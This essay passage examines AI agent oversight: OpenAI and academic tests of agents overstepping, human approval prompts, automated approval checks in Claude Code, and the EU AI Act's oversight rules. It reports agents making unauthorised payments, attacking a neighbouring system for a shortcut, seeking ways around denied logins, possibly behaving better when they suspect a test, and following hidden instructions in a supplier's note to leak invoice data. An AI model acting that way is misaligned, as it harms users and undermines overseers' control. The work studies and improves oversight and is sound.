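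In *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation wants legal duties for chatbot companies instead of voluntary commitments. A law could at least specify who must make the decision and what they must record. But it would need to define a threat more precisely than the law does for therapists, who can use their knowledge of the patient to judge what the law leaves unclear.

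### Better models or better deployment

One view is that this problem will mostly disappear as models improve, and OpenAI's own tests give it considerable support. The company gave its models simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and counted how often they caused harm such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, meaning instructions on when to stop and ask the user.

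| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Switching to the newer model reduced the harm by 82%, while adding the policy to the older model reduced it by 57%. Adding the policy to the newer model made little further difference. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard security problems and left a tempting shortcut in a neighbouring system outside the task, which the instructions did not mention. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the neighbouring system in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

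These results have limits. Every office task had a safe way to finish, which is not always true at work. Astra did worse when it met a barrier such as a denied login. It looked for a way around the barrier in 19% of those runs, though the older model did so in 64%. Astra may also behave better when it suspects a test. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found that the model mentioned being evaluated in about half of its samples at the highest setting, and concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour were not strong evidence either way.

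The other view is that the gap comes from the deployment, meaning the product around the model and the access and instructions a company gives the model. Qu and colleagues ran the same model, Sonnet 4.6, in several coding products. It overstepped in 1.1% of tasks in OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before continuing, and in 27.7% in Claude Code, which they ran with its permission checks turned off. In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 harmless tasks with four products and five models. They attributed 56% of the variation in overstepping to the product, 21% to the model, and the rest to particular combinations of the two.

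A product that does well in one study may not be safe in other conditions. OpenHands had the lowest rates in the first study, but OpenHands with the GLM-5 model had the highest rate in the second, 57.2%. The second study used different tasks and models, and also counted any files that the agent added or deleted without being asked.

The two sets of results are compatible. OpenAI compared an older model with a newer one in the same setting and found a large improvement. *SNARE* compared models from roughly the same period in different products, so the products would probably matter more. Neither comparison shows how much is left to gain from the other approach.

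For hidden safety duties, it is more useful to ask whether an agent fails to perceive a problem, recognise it or act on it. Recognising problems depends mainly on the model and has improved quickly. Perceiving and acting depend much more on what the company provides. A model that has learned a lot about valves still cannot smell solvent if it only receives a list of maintenance requests. When the AI Security Institute tested Astra, the model often asked for permission before doing something questionable (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies (27%). A better model might have waited, but a person answering its requests could also have refused permission.

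The company with the leaking valve could find the source of its problem with a fairly simple test. It could run the agent twice on old lists of requests that are known to include worsening faults, once with only the ability to close requests and once with a way to contact the shift supervisor as well. If the agent reports the faults only in the second run, the company needs to change the deployment. If it misses them in both, someone should check whether the planner could have spotted them from the written requests alone. If so, the company needs a better model or clearer instructions. If not, the planner was relying on information that wasn't in the requests, and the company has to find out what it was before giving the job to an agent.

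## Human approval as a safety measure for AI agents

An approver is a person whose permission is required before an AI agent's action takes effect. Companies often rely on approvers when an agent could do serious damage, such as erasing a live database. Approving is an assigned duty, like a signaller's screen check or a plant operator's response to an alarm, so it raises the same questions of whether the person can do it and how much risk it removes.

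### What approvers see and decide

In the simplest arrangement, the agent pauses, a box shows its next command, and the user clicks to allow or refuse it. Products differ a good deal in when this happens. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five of them in May and June 2026:

| Product | How approval worked |
|---|---|
| Claude, Anthropic's chatbot | Users could set a tool to "needs approval", but Claude sometimes went ahead without asking |
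| Claude Cowork, for desktop work | It asked for access to folders, but users could not withdraw that access from an old session |
| ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot | It asked about every action that needed permission, and users could not approve any in advance |
| ChatGPT's agent mode, which runs a remote browser | Users could not set permissions, and it opened Gmail without asking |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | It asked by default; users could switch to an automated review, but only for all tools at once |

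Anthropic has since moved further away from human approval. In August 2026 it made an automated check the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps.

People who approve each action face many requests that tell them little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and file systems, found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 problem reports. It attributes 80 of these to automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that file contains.

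### Hazards that developers leave to the user

Anthropic's product documents contain conditions much like a signalling supplier's application conditions, although they call them recommendations. These come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) and two earlier descriptions of the automated check, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*:

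| Remaining hazard | What Anthropic leaves to the user or company |
|---|---|
| The check allows a harmful change to an important live system | Review the agent's actions yourself |
| The check knows too little about the surroundings to see the danger | Run the agent in an isolated environment |
| The check treats the company's own servers as outsiders, or misses a local rule | List the systems to trust and the actions to block |

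Unlike a railway company, a software team can switch on an agent without showing that it has met these conditions, or even reading them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that responsibility for oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who have few means to exercise it. This claim is slightly too strong for products with configurable blocking rules, but it is fair for an approval prompt that shows only a command and two buttons.

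### Can an approver do the job?

Of the four conditions for an assigned duty, independent information is the hardest for an approver to meet, because the agent often writes the description of its own proposed action. If the agent fails to detect that a command will erase the user's home folder, its summary will not mention this.

An approver can miss the harm even when the request is accurate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the approver has no reason to refuse, much as the Cambrian signallers had no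 reason to doubt their screen.

Users also get little warning that a request is harmful, because it appears in the same box as the harmless ones. Some commands do stand out. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The agent waits for an answer, which gives the user time to check the request but also delays the user's work. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

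Capacity depends on how many requests the company sends to one person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a reviewer with one that refers 500. In its model of fatigue, each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so referring everything can be less safe than referring only the riskiest actions. This result does not come from tests on people, but respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey reported something similar: 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

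It is hard to tell from approval rates how carefully users review requests. Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and later 97%, and suggests that many click by reflex. But if only one request in 5,000 is harmful, a user who rejected every harmful request and no others would approve 99.98%. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work. This suggests that people do engage with longer proposals, though they may reject a plan just because they prefer a different design.

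### How many harmful requests people catch

Experiments are more informative because researchers know which requests are harmful. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

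The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells an agent that people can leave running. The decline during the session is harder to dismiss, because it resembles the decline Mackworth found in the 1940s in people watching a clock.

People did better in a study where harmful requests were common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided on every action allowed 40.3% of these overreaching actions, or 32% excluding a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% allowed and many may have welcomed. About a third let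 the agent read private messages or recent bank transactions.

Another group in Yan's study could set rules in advance, such as "never spend money". They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask". When the agent then asked about actions they had not requested, they approved two-thirds of them. Participants reported a strong sense of control under every arrangement, so an approver's sense of control is poor evidence that approval works.

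Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions, and divided them among four displays:

| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
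| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the fourth display would show that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. A separate monitor recorded the facts behind this statement without relying on the agent's account. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Rearranging it may also have helped, but the study was too small to rule out no effect. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, 7 of 30 harmful requests were approved with each of the two fuller displays.

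Half the requests these volunteers saw were harmful, which gave them an advantage few approvers have, because people tend to miss things they rarely encounter. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained a tool and 30% when only 1% did.

### How much credit a safety case could claim

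Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 5,000 is harmful. Over 250 working days it makes 50,000 requests, of which ten are harmful. An approver who catches half of these stops five and lets five through. The approver has halved the risk, so a safety case could claim a credit of two. The credit falls quickly if attention drops:

| Harmful requests caught | Number let through each year | Credit |
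|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 2 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 1.3 |
| 14%, about the average for Anthropic's testers | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| 5%, about their rate after 50 prompts | 9.5 | 1.05 |

Process plants usually credit an operator's response to an alarm with a tenfold reduction in risk. To justify the same credit, the approver would have to catch nine out of ten harmful requests. Even the best display in Hossain and colleagues' study would support only about a fourfold reduction.

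Misleading information reduces the credit further. If the agent's description hides the harm in two of the ten requests, an approver who catches half of the other eight stops four, and the credit falls from 2 to 1.7.

The company would also need evidence for the catch rate it claims. This approver sees a harmful request about once every five weeks, and the company may never learn about some that the approver lets through. It could plant harmless test requests that look dangerous, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. If the approver caught 45 of 50, the company could be fairly confident that the true catch rate for requests of that kind was above 78%. Planted requests also give the approver something to find, which may help them stay attentive.

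### Replacing the approver with an automated check

In Claude Code, a second AI model now makes most of the approval decisions that users once made. Before a potentially risky action, it compares the command with the user's messages and a list of dangerous kinds of action. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken argument cannot influence it. It also does not receive the contents of files or web pages the agent has read.

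This check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. On a more realistic set of 52 actions in which Claude had actually overstepped, it missed 17%, and it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. That miss rate would justify a credit of about six, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 30%. Anthropic accepts that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

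Having a person approve the commands that pass the automated check might add very little protection. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of those 116, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. The commands that were hard for the machine were also hard for people, so treating the two protections as independent would overstate their combined effect.

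However, a user and an automated check have different information. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. When a user says "clean up my branches", only the user knows whether that means just the copies on their own computer.

Approvers also do more than say yes or no. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped an agent when necessary. Approval prompts don't require this, so it is probably a tacit duty, if people do what they report. One interviewee asked an agent why it wanted to delete something and, if the reason was good, preferred to delete it personally. Others followed the agent's steps to understand how it had reached a result, which would help them repair the work later.

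An automated check can block a dangerous command, but it does not take over these duties. An agent may spend three hours solving the wrong problem without ever issuing such a command, and a person who is watching can still notice. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often, so people can stop approving every step and still supervise the agent.

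An agent that runs for hours is harder to supervise. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* states that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs research agents overnight, and its engineers review the finished work in the morning. A morning review is sensible for code that they can still reject, but too late for an email that the agent has already sent.

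The check returns the decision to the user after it has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user may have been doing something else for an hour, and has to judge a difficult case without having followed the work. Bainbridge described the same problem for plant operators in 1983.

### The EU's rule on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. This category includes software for screening job applicants but would not normally include an agent that tidies a programmer's files. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The developer must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's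 output.

The developer can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the company that uses it, or both. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires that company to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article requires a person to approve every action or specifies how many errors that person must catch. A company could therefore appoint a trained approver, explain automation bias and still send that person 200 requests a day. A regulator might object that this is not effective oversight or that the approver lacks the necessary support, but the text gives no number that would settle the dispute. The text is more specific about remote biometric identification, where two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A stop button is also of limited use when an agent acts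 as quickly as the one that erased PocketOS's database in nine seconds.

These duties do not apply yet, because an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

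### Where approval works best

Approval is most useful when the approver gets few requests, all for actions that the company cannot undo, and has information from a source other than the agent. In the invented example, suppose only ten of the 200 daily requests are for irreversible actions, such as payments or deletions without a backup, and that requests of this kind include seven of the year's ten harmful ones. The company lets the agent carry out the other 190 daily requests without asking, keeps backups, and repairs the damage from the other three harmful requests.

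An approver who reviews fewer requests can spend longer on each without spending more time in total. In Yan's study, people who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each. At that speed, 200 requests a day would take about 27 minutes. If the approver received only ten requests, the same 27 minutes would allow more than two and a half minutes for each.

If the approver's catch rate rose from 14% of harmful requests to two-thirds, the number of irreversible ones getting through would fall from about six a year to just over two. The two-thirds figure may be optimistic. It is somewhat below the best result in Hossain and colleagues' study, but harmful requests would still be much rarer here, at about one in 360, than in that study.

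The separate source must also be reliable. Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 harmful steps in a test without people, so a display that relied on it would sometimes leave out a harmful consequence. The display should show when evidence is missing, because an approver may otherwise assume that the step is safe.

If two irreversible losses a year are still too many, the company has to choose a remedy higher in the order of preference and remove the agent's ability to do the damage. An agent that closes duplicate maintenance requests doesn't need permission to delete the database that holds them, and without that permission it cannot delete the database, however tired the approver is.
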